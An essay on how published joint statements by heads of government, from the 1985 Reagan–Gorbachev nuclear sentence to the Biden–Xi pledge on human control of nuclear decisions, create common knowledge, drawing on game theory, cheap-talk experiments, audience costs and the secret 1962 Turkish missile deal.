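# Joint leader declarations as instruments of common knowledge, from Reagan–Gorbachev to Biden–Xi

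## Common knowledge and what it takes to create it

A joint leader declaration is a text that heads of government agree word for word and publish as their own. Such texts usually create no legal duty and set up no inspections. In the best-known example, the American president, Ronald Reagan, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 2022 the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) repeated the sentence. Leaders have since used similar wording about artificial intelligence in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 commitment that a person and not an AI system decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and in texts from Washington and Shenzhen in the autumn of 2026.

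It is puzzling that Reagan and Gorbachev took so much trouble over the 1985 sentence, since each could have simply told the other across the table that he thought a nuclear war unwinnable. Their officials spent the night of 20 November negotiating a joint statement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit. The heading of the White House's *Joint Statement* (1985) gives a release time of 10:00 the next morning in Geneva, and both leaders spoke to reporters about it. Their representatives at the United Nations then asked for the statement to be distributed as an official document of the General Assembly, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020).

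Part of the answer is that everybody can know something without knowing that everybody else knows it. Publication can give people that second kind of knowledge, which a private message often can't. This distinction is not evidence of what motivated Reagan and Gorbachev.

### Mutual and common knowledge

A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, whether or not they know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she alone knows. Then one says aloud that the instructor will be late again. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the fact is now common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge thus involves higher-order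 beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses E to mean "everyone in the group knows that". Mutual knowledge of a fact p is Ep, and common knowledge of p means that Ep, EEp, EEEp are all true, for every finite number of Es.

Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that the extra levels of knowledge change what people do. Alice and Bob are playing with some clean friends, and both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows. Their father now announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. The first time, everyone answers no. Alice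 can then infer from Bob's "no" that he sees mud, which must be on her because everyone else is clean. Bob reasons the same way, so both answer yes the second time. Without the announcement they would keep answering no forever, even though their father only told them something they could already see. The same words would not have helped if he had whispered them to each child without the others knowing.

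Nobody can hold an infinite stack of beliefs in their head. The philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) contains the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, answered that people don't need to think through every level, as long as they share a basis for them. This basis is a state of affairs that holds and that everyone has reason to believe holds. It also gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it holds, and it indicates some further fact to all of them. If people also know that they share the same background and standards of inference, each level of the stack follows from the one below. The release of the Geneva statement could serve as such a basis, with the further fact being that both leaders had put their names to the sentence.

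The economist Robert Aumann gave a more precise test in 1976. He took all the possible states of the world and, for each of two people, grouped together the states that person can't tell apart. A chain starts at the actual state, moves to any state in the same group for one person, then to any state in the same group for the other, and so on. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state that such a chain can reach. The test is demanding because even a possibility that neither person takes seriously defeats common knowledge if the fact is false there and some chain of "for all he knows, for all she knows" leads to it.

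A public event, in the technical sense, is one that everyone knows about whenever it happens. No chain can lead from a state where such an event occurred to a state where it didn't, because the person at each step would notice the difference. The event therefore becomes common knowledge at once.

### Why messages don't add up to an announcement

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe uses common knowledge to explain ceremonies, rallies and advertising. In his basic example, two colleagues are standing far apart on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If they catch each other's eye as she shouts, they both get off. If one sees the other look up but can't tell whether the other has seen him, he stays on, even though both heard the invitation.

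The same message can be more or less public depending on how it is delivered. During the 1996 Republican primary, callers working for Bob Dole's campaign telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan, and a spokesman defended the calls by saying they matched the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that a television viewer knows other people are watching the same commercial, while a voter who gets a call has little idea whether anyone else got one. He also cites Egypt, where a rise in the price of bread brought riots in 1977 and the government afterwards began making loaves smaller. A buyer could notice that her own loaf had shrunk but couldn't tell how many others had noticed.

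In the coordinated attack problem, computer scientists studied whether enough private messages could replace a single announcement. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy between them. They win if both attack and lose if only one does, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but won't move until he knows that the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting for it, so he won't move until he knows that it arrived, and A must acknowledge the acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses point out that each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, so no finite number of deliveries creates common knowledge, even if the messenger gets through every time.

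To prove this, suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after k+1 deliveries and no plan did so after k. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two always attack together, the other must attack whether or not it arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Repeating this step reduces the required number to zero, at which point B has heard nothing about an attack.

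*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) models a related problem using payoffs and probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to dine wherever their favourite chef is cooking. He is at restaurant A or restaurant B, with A slightly more likely, and only Lizzi finds out which. Each gets 2 if they find him together, anyone who turns up alone at B loses 4, and every other outcome is worth nothing. When he is at B, Lizzi's computer e-mails Joanna's, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost. Each message has the same small chance of being lost.

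If Joanna receives nothing, she goes to A, the likelier and safer place. If Lizzi sends her message and hears nothing back, either the message was lost or Joanna's confirmation was. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. Lizzi therefore thinks Joanna has more likely than not heard nothing, and doesn't risk going to B. If Joanna receives the message but her confirmation goes unanswered, she reasons the same way about Lizzi, and the same reasoning applies to every further confirmation. Even after seventeen confirmations, both go to A, just as they would after none. Rubinstein thought that real people would behave differently, and he was surely right, but the example shows that "almost" common knowledge, in the sense of very many levels, may be useless to people who reason strictly.

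Two people talking in the same room avoid this problem, so Reagan and Gorbachev could have created common knowledge between themselves without a public statement. But common knowledge is specific to a group, and an arms race is also driven by the expectations of defence ministries, general staffs, allied governments and the leaders' successors. To inform them privately, the leaders would have had to send many separate messages, and each recipient would have been unsure who else had received one.

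### Restraint or racing

In a simple game, two rival governments, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing, meaning an arms build-up. The payoffs are invented, and the first number in each pair is A's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A side that races gets 3 whatever the other side does. A side that shows restraint gets 4 if the other side does too, and otherwise nothing. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability q, A gets 4q on average by showing restraint. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing for A only if A is at least 75% confident that B will show restraint, and the same is true for B.

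Suppose that these payoffs describe leaders who fear nuclear war, and that a leader who doesn't fear it races regardless. A and B both fear it, and each knows that the other does. But A thinks there is only a 60% chance that B knows A fears it. Assume that if B doesn't know, B races to be safe, because A might be a leader who races regardless. A can then give B's restraint a probability of at most 60%. Restraint has an expected payoff of at most 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for A, while racing gives 3, so A races. If B foresees this, B races too. Both get 3 instead of 4, although neither wants a war and each knows that the other doesn't.

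A private assurance can resolve this doubt but leave the next one unresolved. Suppose B learns that A fears war, and A is certain that B has learned it. B must still be 75% confident that A will show restraint, which depends on whether A is certain that B knows. If B thinks there is only a 60% chance that A is certain, B races. A public statement that both sides fear war addresses the doubts at every level at once, provided that both sides believe it.

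Even then, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. If each side expects the other to race, racing remains the best reply, since 3 is better than 0. The example also assumes a coordination problem, where each side wants to do its part so long as the other does. Chwe distinguishes this from the prisoners' dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If each side's payoff for racing against a restrained rival were 5 instead of 3, no amount of knowledge about each other's fears would make restraint the better choice in a single round. Governments would then need penalties for racing, or future dealings that racing would put at risk. How far a public sentence could help in a real arms race depends heavily on which game the leaders are in, and the theory of common knowledge can't determine that.

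### A standard that people can meet

Strict common knowledge is probably out of reach, or at least very rare. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argued in 2018 that people never have it. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, Alice and Bob look at a toy boat whose mast is 300 centimetres tall. They obviously seem to have common knowledge that it is taller than 100 centimetres. But eyesight is imprecise, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 centimetres tall to Bob. If it did, then for all he knew, it might look 298 to her, and so on down to 100. Lederman doesn't think this matters much in practice, because he holds that ordinary people coordinate easily by not taking one another for perfect reasoners.

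Game theorists have a weaker standard, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet set out in 1989. It replaces certainty with a chosen level of confidence p, say 90%. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines an event as common p-belief when each person is at least that confident of the event, each is at least that confident that they all are, and so on. With p close to one, outcomes resemble those under common knowledge. *Being realistic about common knowledge*, by the philosopher Cedric Paternotte, rebuilds Lewis's account for people with limited minds and finds the result formally equivalent to probabilistic common belief.

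In the restraint game, the threshold p is 75%. Suppose governments A and B publish a joint statement. A is 95% confident that B has taken it in and 90% confident that, if so, B means it. A is therefore about 86% confident (0.95 × 0.9) that B has taken in the statement and means it. If B's figures are the same, each side can show restraint on the basis of the statement and expect the other to do likewise, although neither is certain. Neither has to compute the higher levels of belief about the other's beliefs. It is enough that, whenever the statement is public and both sides mean it, each side is at least 75% confident that both conditions hold.

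Separate private impressions easily fail even this weaker standard. Kajii and Morris describe two people who each observe a number, with a small random gap between the two observations. Suppose a claim is false over some stretch of the scale, for instance that the danger exceeds a certain level. Someone whose number is at the boundary thinks there is an even chance that the other person's number falls where the claim is false. To be confident that it doesn't, he needs his own number to be some margin away from the boundary. To be confident that the other person is also confident, he needs a slightly wider margin, and each further level widens it again until no number on the scale is far enough away. For any p above one half, the claim is never common p-belief if the gap is small enough but not zero, whereas with no gap it is common p-belief whenever it is true.

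An objection to Lederman that the philosopher Daniel Immerman raised in 2021 gives a reason to care about exact wording. Immerman argued that the chain in Lederman's argument breaks wherever there are values that nobody would entertain, as would happen if Alice and Bob knew that no mast was between 100 and 300 centimetres tall. Printed wording seems to have many such gaps. Two delegations may leave a conversation with slightly different ideas of how alarmed the other side was, but they are unlikely to disagree about which words are on a page that both have approved, even if they interpret those words differently.

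### Four ways to agree

Governments can record a shared view in several ways, which differ in what becomes common knowledge and among whom. A private understanding, which the parties convey to each other without announcing it, can be common knowledge among the few people present and unknown to everyone else. Often it isn't common knowledge even among those present, because diplomats hint. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, argues that blunt statements generate common knowledge and euphemisms do not. A rival who takes a hint can't be sure the speaker knows he took it.

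Parallel readouts are separate accounts of one meeting, each written and published by one government. Everyone can therefore know what each government claims happened, and readers can infer an agreement where the accounts overlap. But if one government omits a point that the other reports, readers have to guess whether it disagreed or merely preferred not to mention the point. A joint text removes that guess because all the parties publish the same words as their own.

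A treaty also binds its parties in law. The Geneva statement (Reagan Library, 1985) shows the difference. Reagan and Gorbachev "have agreed" that a nuclear war cannot be won, but their agreement creates no legal duty. A few paragraphs later, they reaffirm their commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear arms. That duty came from the treaty and would have existed even if they had never gone to Geneva.

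### Knowing the words and knowing the belief

In the muddy children puzzle, everyone assumes that the father is truthful. In a similar puzzle, a cook announces that at least one of the diners has sauce on her face, and the diners assume that the cook is honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* call this assumption crucial, because without it the announcement might produce common belief but not knowledge. Lewis came to regret his term "common knowledge" for much the same reason. He wrote in 1978 that what people share in this way may be false, and that "there is no assurance that it will be knowledge".

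Rival leaders can't take each other's honesty for granted. A sentence about nuclear war is easy to say, and a government planning an arms race would have every reason to say it. Publication in Geneva made it common knowledge that Reagan and Gorbachev had said the words, but not that either man believed them. Reagan made a similar distinction that same morning when he told reporters that real confidence "must be built on deeds, not simply words" (Reagan Library, 1985).

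In the restraint game, A may race even if it is certain that B has read the statement, approved it and knows that A has done the same. If A thinks there is only a 60% chance that B is sincere, restraint is again worth no more than 2.4, so A races.

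## What public joint wording could add to a private understanding

Two leaders who have already talked frankly may still gain from publishing an agreed sentence. It can become common knowledge among people who weren't in the room, and a leader who goes back on it may lose support. Other governments can adopt the same wording and quote it back to the leaders, and officials at home can read it as an instruction. States that took no part in the talks may feel safer. Each side can also learn something about the other while negotiating the wording.

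Rivals can lie, however, and Robert Aumann argued that in some games a promise to cooperate tells the other player nothing. If that is true of arms races, publishing the leaders' joint statement would make it common knowledge but no more informative.

### Common knowledge between the leaders

Publishing joint wording informs everyone else, and it may also help the leaders themselves. Two leaders can create common knowledge between themselves just by talking, but some experimental evidence suggests that people tend to overestimate how much of it a private exchange has created.

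In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014), participants decided whether to attempt risky cooperation with a partner. More of them attempted it when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or when each had learned the payoffs separately. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that people reason about one another's beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) point out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that corals time their spawning by the full moon without any such reasoning.

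De Freitas and his co-authors therefore asked people about beliefs directly. In their first study, 60 participants read stories about Edward and Sally. In one version, a car crashes in front of the garden where both are standing. In another, only Edward is outside, and Sally's roommate tells her that Edward saw the crash. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was thinking things like "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", with up to six layers of knowing. When the event was public, average certainty fell only from about 88 for the event itself to about 73 for the six-layer belief.

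Participants also considered a sentence with eighteen layers, which nobody could follow. About 63% thought Edward would be justified in believing it when the event was public, compared with 23% when one character secretly knew what the other knew. In a second study, which used cartoons and had 57 participants, the figures were about 90% for a public event and 18% for one that each character had seen privately.

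Those 18% were wrong, and in the same private condition participants' ratings averaged 30 to 36 for beliefs that Edward had no grounds for. Two of the three authors made this kind of mistake while designing the study, until their colleague spotted it. Leaders and their aides may well make it too, and leave a private meeting convinced that the other side knows what they know. A published text reduces that risk. But the samples were small, and Edward and Sally had no reason to deceive each other.

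### When a promise tells a rival nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Such a message can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she has reason to tell the truth, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing.

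In their terms, a message is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise should also be self-committing, which means the sender has a reason to keep it if the listener believes it. If two friends want to eat together, one telling the other "I'm off to Eatery 2" meets both conditions.

In the restraint-or-racing game, racing yielded a payoff of 3 whatever the rival did, so a government that planned to race gained nothing by persuading its rival to show restraint. Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival yields 3.5, perhaps because the side that pulls ahead can coerce the other.

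| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3.5 |
| **A races** | 3.5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks B will show restraint with probability q, restraint still gives A an average of 4q. The average from racing is now 3.5q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 0.5q. Restraint is at least as good only if 3.5q is at least 3, so A must be at least about 86% confident that B will show restraint, up from 75%.

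The change also makes A's promise of restraint uninformative. Even if A plans to race, it now wants B to hold back, because it gets 3.5 if B does and 3 if B races. A therefore promises restraint whether or not it means it, and B has no reason to change its mind about A. The promise is still self-committing, since if A expects B to show restraint, it gets 4 by keeping the promise and only 3.5 by racing, but it is no longer self-signalling.

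Aumann made this argument about a game with the same structure in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), concluding that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". Publishing the agreement doesn't change this, because everyone knows that a government planning to race would have promised the same thing.

The objection doesn't apply to the original payoffs, where a racing government gains nothing from its rival's restraint, so even a slight dislike of lying would keep it from making a false promise. The objection is also weaker if leaders choose their policy after they speak, as Farrell pointed out in 1988. A leader who has not yet decided, and who expects the other side to believe the promise, does best by keeping it.

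Punishment can also overcome the objection, but only if it is severe. Suppose the game repeats every year, and A promises restraint and then races. A gains 0.5 in the first year. If B responds only by racing from then on, A gets 3 a year, the same as if nobody had promised anything, so A comes out ahead by lying. If B's response leaves A with 2 a year instead, A loses more in one such year than it gained by lying, unless it cares less than half as much about next year as about this one. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about firms that invite each other to fix prices.

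Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still help players coordinate a good deal. Two groups of experimenters have tested this, with conflicting results.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports two games played by students in Manchester. In both, each player could play safe or take a risk that paid 1,000 points if the partner took it too and nothing otherwise. In the first game, playing safe paid 800 whatever the partner did. In the second, playing safe paid 700 if the partner also played safe and 900 if the partner took the risk, so a player who meant to play safe had a reason to mislead the partner. In some sessions, the players first sent each other messages stating their intended choices.

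Players promised to take the risk about equally often in both games. When both promised, both kept their word 137 times out of 148 in the first game but only 32 times out of 130 in the second. A promise that people only half believe can leave the more trusting side worse off than silence would. In the second game, talk raised the share of rounds in which only one player took the risk from 27% to 47%.

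Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got much more encouraging results in Barcelona with three versions of Aumann's game. In each round, one player in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, which the other then read. He also had some senders choose their move before writing the message, and the receivers knew this. For comparison, he reports an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1992), who used the payoffs of the first Manchester game.

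| Experiment | Could a player gain by lying? | Messages | Both took the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | None | 0% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One-way | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Two-way | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | No | None | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | No | Two-way | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Yes | None | 5.5% |
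| Clark and colleagues, second game | Yes | Two-way | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | None | 16% |
| Charness | Yes | One-way | 86% |
| Charness, sender has already acted | Yes | One-way | 38% |
| Charness, payoffs of the second Manchester game | Yes | One-way | 84% |

The Barcelona students believed some messages and not others. When Charness gave them a prisoners' dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but they kept the promise only about one time in ten, and receivers trusted it about as rarely. He could not explain why identical payoffs produced 84% in one city and 18.5% in the other. Perhaps two simultaneous messages are harder to interpret than one, handwritten promises are more convincing than typed ones, or students in Barcelona expected more of each other.

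So Aumann's logic is sound, but it predicts people's behavior poorly. The discouraging results probably fit summits better, because a joint text is a two-way message and, by the time leaders meet, their governments have usually been building weapons for years, much like the senders who had already acted. But the students faced strangers, while governments deal with each other for decades and can punish deceit. The stakes were also tiny. A student in the second Manchester game who trusted the wrong partner lost about 50 pence, whereas a government that does so may be risking its survival.

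### The price of going back on a public sentence

A message is no longer cheap talk if the sender would suffer for breaking it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or they can tie their own hands by speaking in public, so that they face an audience cost, meaning harm at home or abroad, if they don't follow through. Issuing a joint text costs almost nothing, so if it is a costly signal at all, it must be because it ties the leaders' hands.

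In the altered restraint game, suppose that a government loses 0.6 in support if it races after publicly promising restraint. It can gain at most 0.5 by fooling its rival, so a government that plans to race would rather not promise, which makes the promise informative. The potential loss of support also makes restraint easier for a government that has promised it. Racing is now worth 2.4 + 0.5q to that government, so it needs to be only about 69% confident that its rival will show restraint, instead of 86%. A government that breaks a private promise doesn't lose this support, because the audience never heard the promise.

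It is less clear that any audience would punish leaders for going back on a joint statement. Reagan or Gorbachev could have ordered a thousand new missiles without contradicting the 1985 sentence, by arguing that they made war less likely. Leaders can break even a precise public commitment with little penalty. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. They stayed, and he had withdrawn the ultimatum by the following May.

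Most of the experimental evidence comes from surveys of Americans. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz reported that respondents disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene in a foreign crisis and then backed down than of one who had stayed out. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in 2011 that voters care more about the policy than about whether the leader was consistent, and that leaders avoid making threats they can't escape. In a 2012 study of great-power crises, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little sign that audience costs, the domestic penalties for backing down, had mattered. A 2015 experiment by Jack Levy and colleagues is closer to a promise of restraint. Respondents also gave lower ratings to a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. This suggests that leaders can lose support for breaking a public promise of peace, at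 least in a democracy and when the breach is as visible as sending troops.

If leaders risk more by going back on public statements than on private ones, governments should take a rival's public statements more seriously. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested this on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. They drew Soviet public statements from 10,715 American transcripts of broadcasts and press releases, and private ones from 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables reporting what Soviet officials had said. They used 3,726 White House papers to see how American leaders interpreted these statements. They also counted 91 hostile acts reported in the *New York Times*, most of them cases where Soviet or East German forces had stopped or detained military convoys.

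The two researchers classified about 1,900 passages by hand according to whether they expressed or reported a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They then trained a statistical model to classify the rest, and checked whether White House concern rose in weeks with more threats. One extra private threat from a senior Soviet official was associated with a long-run rise of about 8% in the number of White House documents expressing concern, and one extra hostile act with a rise of about 15%. The rise for a public threat was about 2%, indistinguishable from zero. When they controlled for elections, other disputes and the change of president, the figures were 5% for private threats, 12% for hostile acts and 3% for public threats.

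The gap between private and public statements is less certain than it looks. For senior officials, the coefficient is 0.116 for private threats (standard error 0.027) and 0.024 for public ones (standard error 0.067), so the difference could easily be due to chance. It is clearer when the analysis includes officials of every rank. Because the method relies on timing, a private threat and a memo expressing worry may also both have been reactions to the same event.

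Katagiri and Min attribute their result to noise in public statements. The Soviet Union made a great many public statements about Berlin to many audiences, so any one of them was easy to miss or dismiss. Hostility scores also varied more widely for public statements than for private ones. In October 1961 John F. Kennedy told Khrushchev that their letters could be free of Cold War polemics because nobody else would see them.

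That explanation applies much less to a joint text, because such texts are rare and the rival helps to write them. The Berlin figures also concern threats, and they measure alarm. Governments have a reason to exaggerate how far they will go when they make threats and how peaceful they are when they offer reassurance. A White House that took little notice of Soviet bluster on the radio might have taken seriously a sentence that Khrushchev had agreed word for word with Kennedy. The Berlin study still gives a reason to expect deeds to count for more than either kind of statement.

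### A phrase to converge on and quote

A focal point is an option that people converge on because each expects the others to pick it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go if they had arranged to meet someone in New York without naming a place, and the most popular answer was Grand Central Station. Schelling thought that nearly all real decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests, according to the Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on his work. For example, two rivals may both want to avoid war but share few other goals.

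A published sentence could become a focal point between such rivals. In a crisis, an official who has to guess what the other side considers unacceptable can start from the words both leaders signed. Barry O'Neill's *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999) describes symbolic events that work this way, giving people a shared expectation to act on without conveying new information. A sentence that works this way could be useful even if Aumann is right that it gives no information about anyone's intentions.

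Farrell and Rabin are unimpressed by focal points, because people who need to coordinate can usually talk. Old focal points are also seldom the best choice for a new situation. In their example, a small town has three good restaurants and a poor one at the railway station, where people go if they forgot to agree on a meeting place. Two diners who meet at the station each get a payoff of 1, but they would have got 3 each if they had talked in the car park first.

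But governments can't always talk privately when they need to. During a crisis, the lines may be down, the other side may suspect a trick, and the officials who have to coordinate may never have met. A joint sentence lets leaders have that conversation in advance. Outsiders can also hold a government to it. For example, a critic can quote the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev sentence in full and ask how a new weapon fits with it. Later governments can also reuse the wording, as five did in 2022, instead of drafting a new sentence.

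The declaration that nuclear war "must never be fought" is a weaker focal point than Grand Central Station, since it doesn't tell anyone how many missiles to build. But its vagueness may make it believable. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which a job applicant would like to exaggerate her ability a little. If the employer believed precise claims, she would always exaggerate, so he can't trust them. If she can only say whether her ability is roughly good or bad, she tells the truth, because lying might put her in a job she can't do. Rivals whose interests partly conflict may likewise be able to make only general claims credibly.

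### Officials at home

A leader's private understanding with a rival has to reach the people who write war plans and order weapons, who already have much else to read. Katagiri and Min quote Henry Kissinger's complaint that a new secretary of state finds "stacks of dispatches" awaiting urgent initials. They also found that only 13 of 172 U.S. National Security Council meetings between 1958 and November 1963 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin, although Berlin was one of the most likely places for a nuclear war to start. Published joint wording reaches planners, procurement officers and diplomats at the same time, and any official who favours restraint can then cite the leader's own words.

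A classified order would direct a leader's own officials more precisely than a public declaration, and disobeying one can end a career. Officials who read the declaration in the newspaper but receive no new orders may reasonably conclude that it was for show. Publication is therefore probably a poor substitute for internal orders, though it can supplement them.

Public joint wording has the advantage that the other side's officials can read it too. When Biden and Xi said in 2024 that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, Chinese planners could see what Biden had told the American military, and American planners could see what Xi had told his. Neither group could have learned this from a secret order without very good spies.

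### States outside the talks

Public wording can reassure other governments, which have a stake in whether two nuclear powers fight. A private conversation they don't know about can't. When the five nuclear-weapon states repeated the 1985 sentence in 2022, every state without such weapons could read it. A neighbour that feels safer may be slower to seek nuclear weapons, though other factors also matter.

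Writing for onlookers can weaken the message to the rival, who may dismiss it as a performance. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Richard Nixon's administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show Moscow its resolve. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, according to Katagiri and Min. Allies may also be more worried than reassured when two great powers settle something without consulting them.

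The 1973 alert was one government's move, which the other had to interpret from a distance. The parties to a joint text, by contrast, have argued over its wording and have a fair idea of which audience each phrase is meant for. Even if both rivals discount the text completely, it may still reassure other states, which can complain later if either rival ignores it.

### What bargaining over the words reveals

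Negotiators learn from each other's drafts. If one delegation proposes to renounce a certain kind of attack and the other strikes out the clause, the first learns something it might have missed in a friendly conversation.

How much a government learns when the other side strikes out a clause depends on why the other side did it. A government may refuse to rule out an attack because it plans one, but also because its ministries disagree or because it never discusses its plans. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job candidate knows which of two tasks is worth doing and will earn more if she keeps this secret until the firm hires her. She refuses to answer whichever task it is, so the firm can infer nothing from her refusal. Similarly, striking out a clause is informative only if a government with nothing to hide would have left it in. Quick agreement reveals even less, because a government that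 considers the words worthless will sign almost anything.

Two governments could also get this benefit by bargaining over a text they keep secret, but they would have less reason to argue about the wording if nobody else would read it. Officials who spend half a night on one adjective presumably expect someone to hold their leader to it. Bargaining is therefore most revealing when the published text will have consequences, whether through audience costs or because other people will quote it.

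Bargaining over a joint text can use up much of what the two sides stood to gain from agreeing, since each may want a text but prefer its own version. Farrell and Rabin compare this to a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. Rabin showed that the loss is limited if the talks go on long enough, because either party can always give up and tell the other to choose. A government in that position can sign its rival's draft if it prefers the draft to no text at all.

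## Private deals and public texts, 1962 to 1979

The best-known private understanding of the Cold War concerned American missiles in Turkey and stayed secret for years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Americans refused to put it on paper, so there was no wording to bargain over. In 1972 Richard Nixon published joint texts with both of his communist rivals, China and the Soviet Union. He and the Chinese set out their disagreements at length. With the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, he signed general principles that each man could interpret in his own way.

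### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 John F. Kennedy blockaded Cuba and demanded that Nikita Khrushchev remove the nuclear missiles he was secretly installing there. On 27 October Khrushchev asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return. That evening the president sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to talk to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

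Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that Robert Kennedy offered an assurance against invading Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in withdrawing the Jupiter missiles, but would need four or five months and could say nothing in public. Kennedy explained that NATO had formally approved the missiles and that announcing their withdrawal now "would seriously tear apart NATO". He said that only two or three other people in Washington knew of the offer.

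The Americans remembered secrecy as a condition of the offer. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote in an account reprinted by the National Security Archive that Robert Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void". On secrecy, Dobrynin reported in his cable only that Kennedy had called his remarks extremely confidential.

Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles, then tried to confirm the Turkish part of the deal in a private letter. Robert Kennedy gave the letter back. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Kennedy feared that such a letter might surface and do "irreparable harm" to his career. He offered his word instead, and pointed out that his brother had already kept an equally informal promise to withdraw soldiers from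 Thailand.

The president kept this promise too. The U.S. Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963, although its leaders did not know they were carrying out a deal with Moscow (National Security Archive, 2023).

A private promise between enemies can work without publicity, but this one was unusually easy to keep. Kennedy already wanted to replace the obsolete Jupiters with missiles on submarines. In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, six of his advisers (Rusk, McNamara and colleagues, 1982) stressed that he could order the removal without Congress. They concluded that a secret assurance is justified if a government can keep its word and has no other way to avoid grave damage to its interests. Khrushchev could also find out within months whether Kennedy had cheated. A promise to show restraint in an arms race has none of these advantages, since thousands of officials have to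 act on it for years and a rival may be slow to notice a breach.

Even the few people who knew about the assurance disagreed about what it was. Dobrynin reported an "understanding", and wrote that Robert Kennedy had confirmed the word. Rusk and his colleagues insisted twenty years later that it "could not be a 'deal'", because the president had merely informed Moscow of a decision he had already made. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit that this was part of the deal". Sorensen had cut the passage when he edited the diary for publication. The Americans probably denied the deal more to protect appearances than because of any real misunderstanding, since both sides knew which missiles had to be removed.

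### What secrecy cost

President Kennedy misled many people to protect the secret. He told former president Harry Truman that he had rejected a trade. He also secretly edited a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich" because Stevenson had suggested a trade, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). The same article made famous the line that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" until the Soviets blinked.

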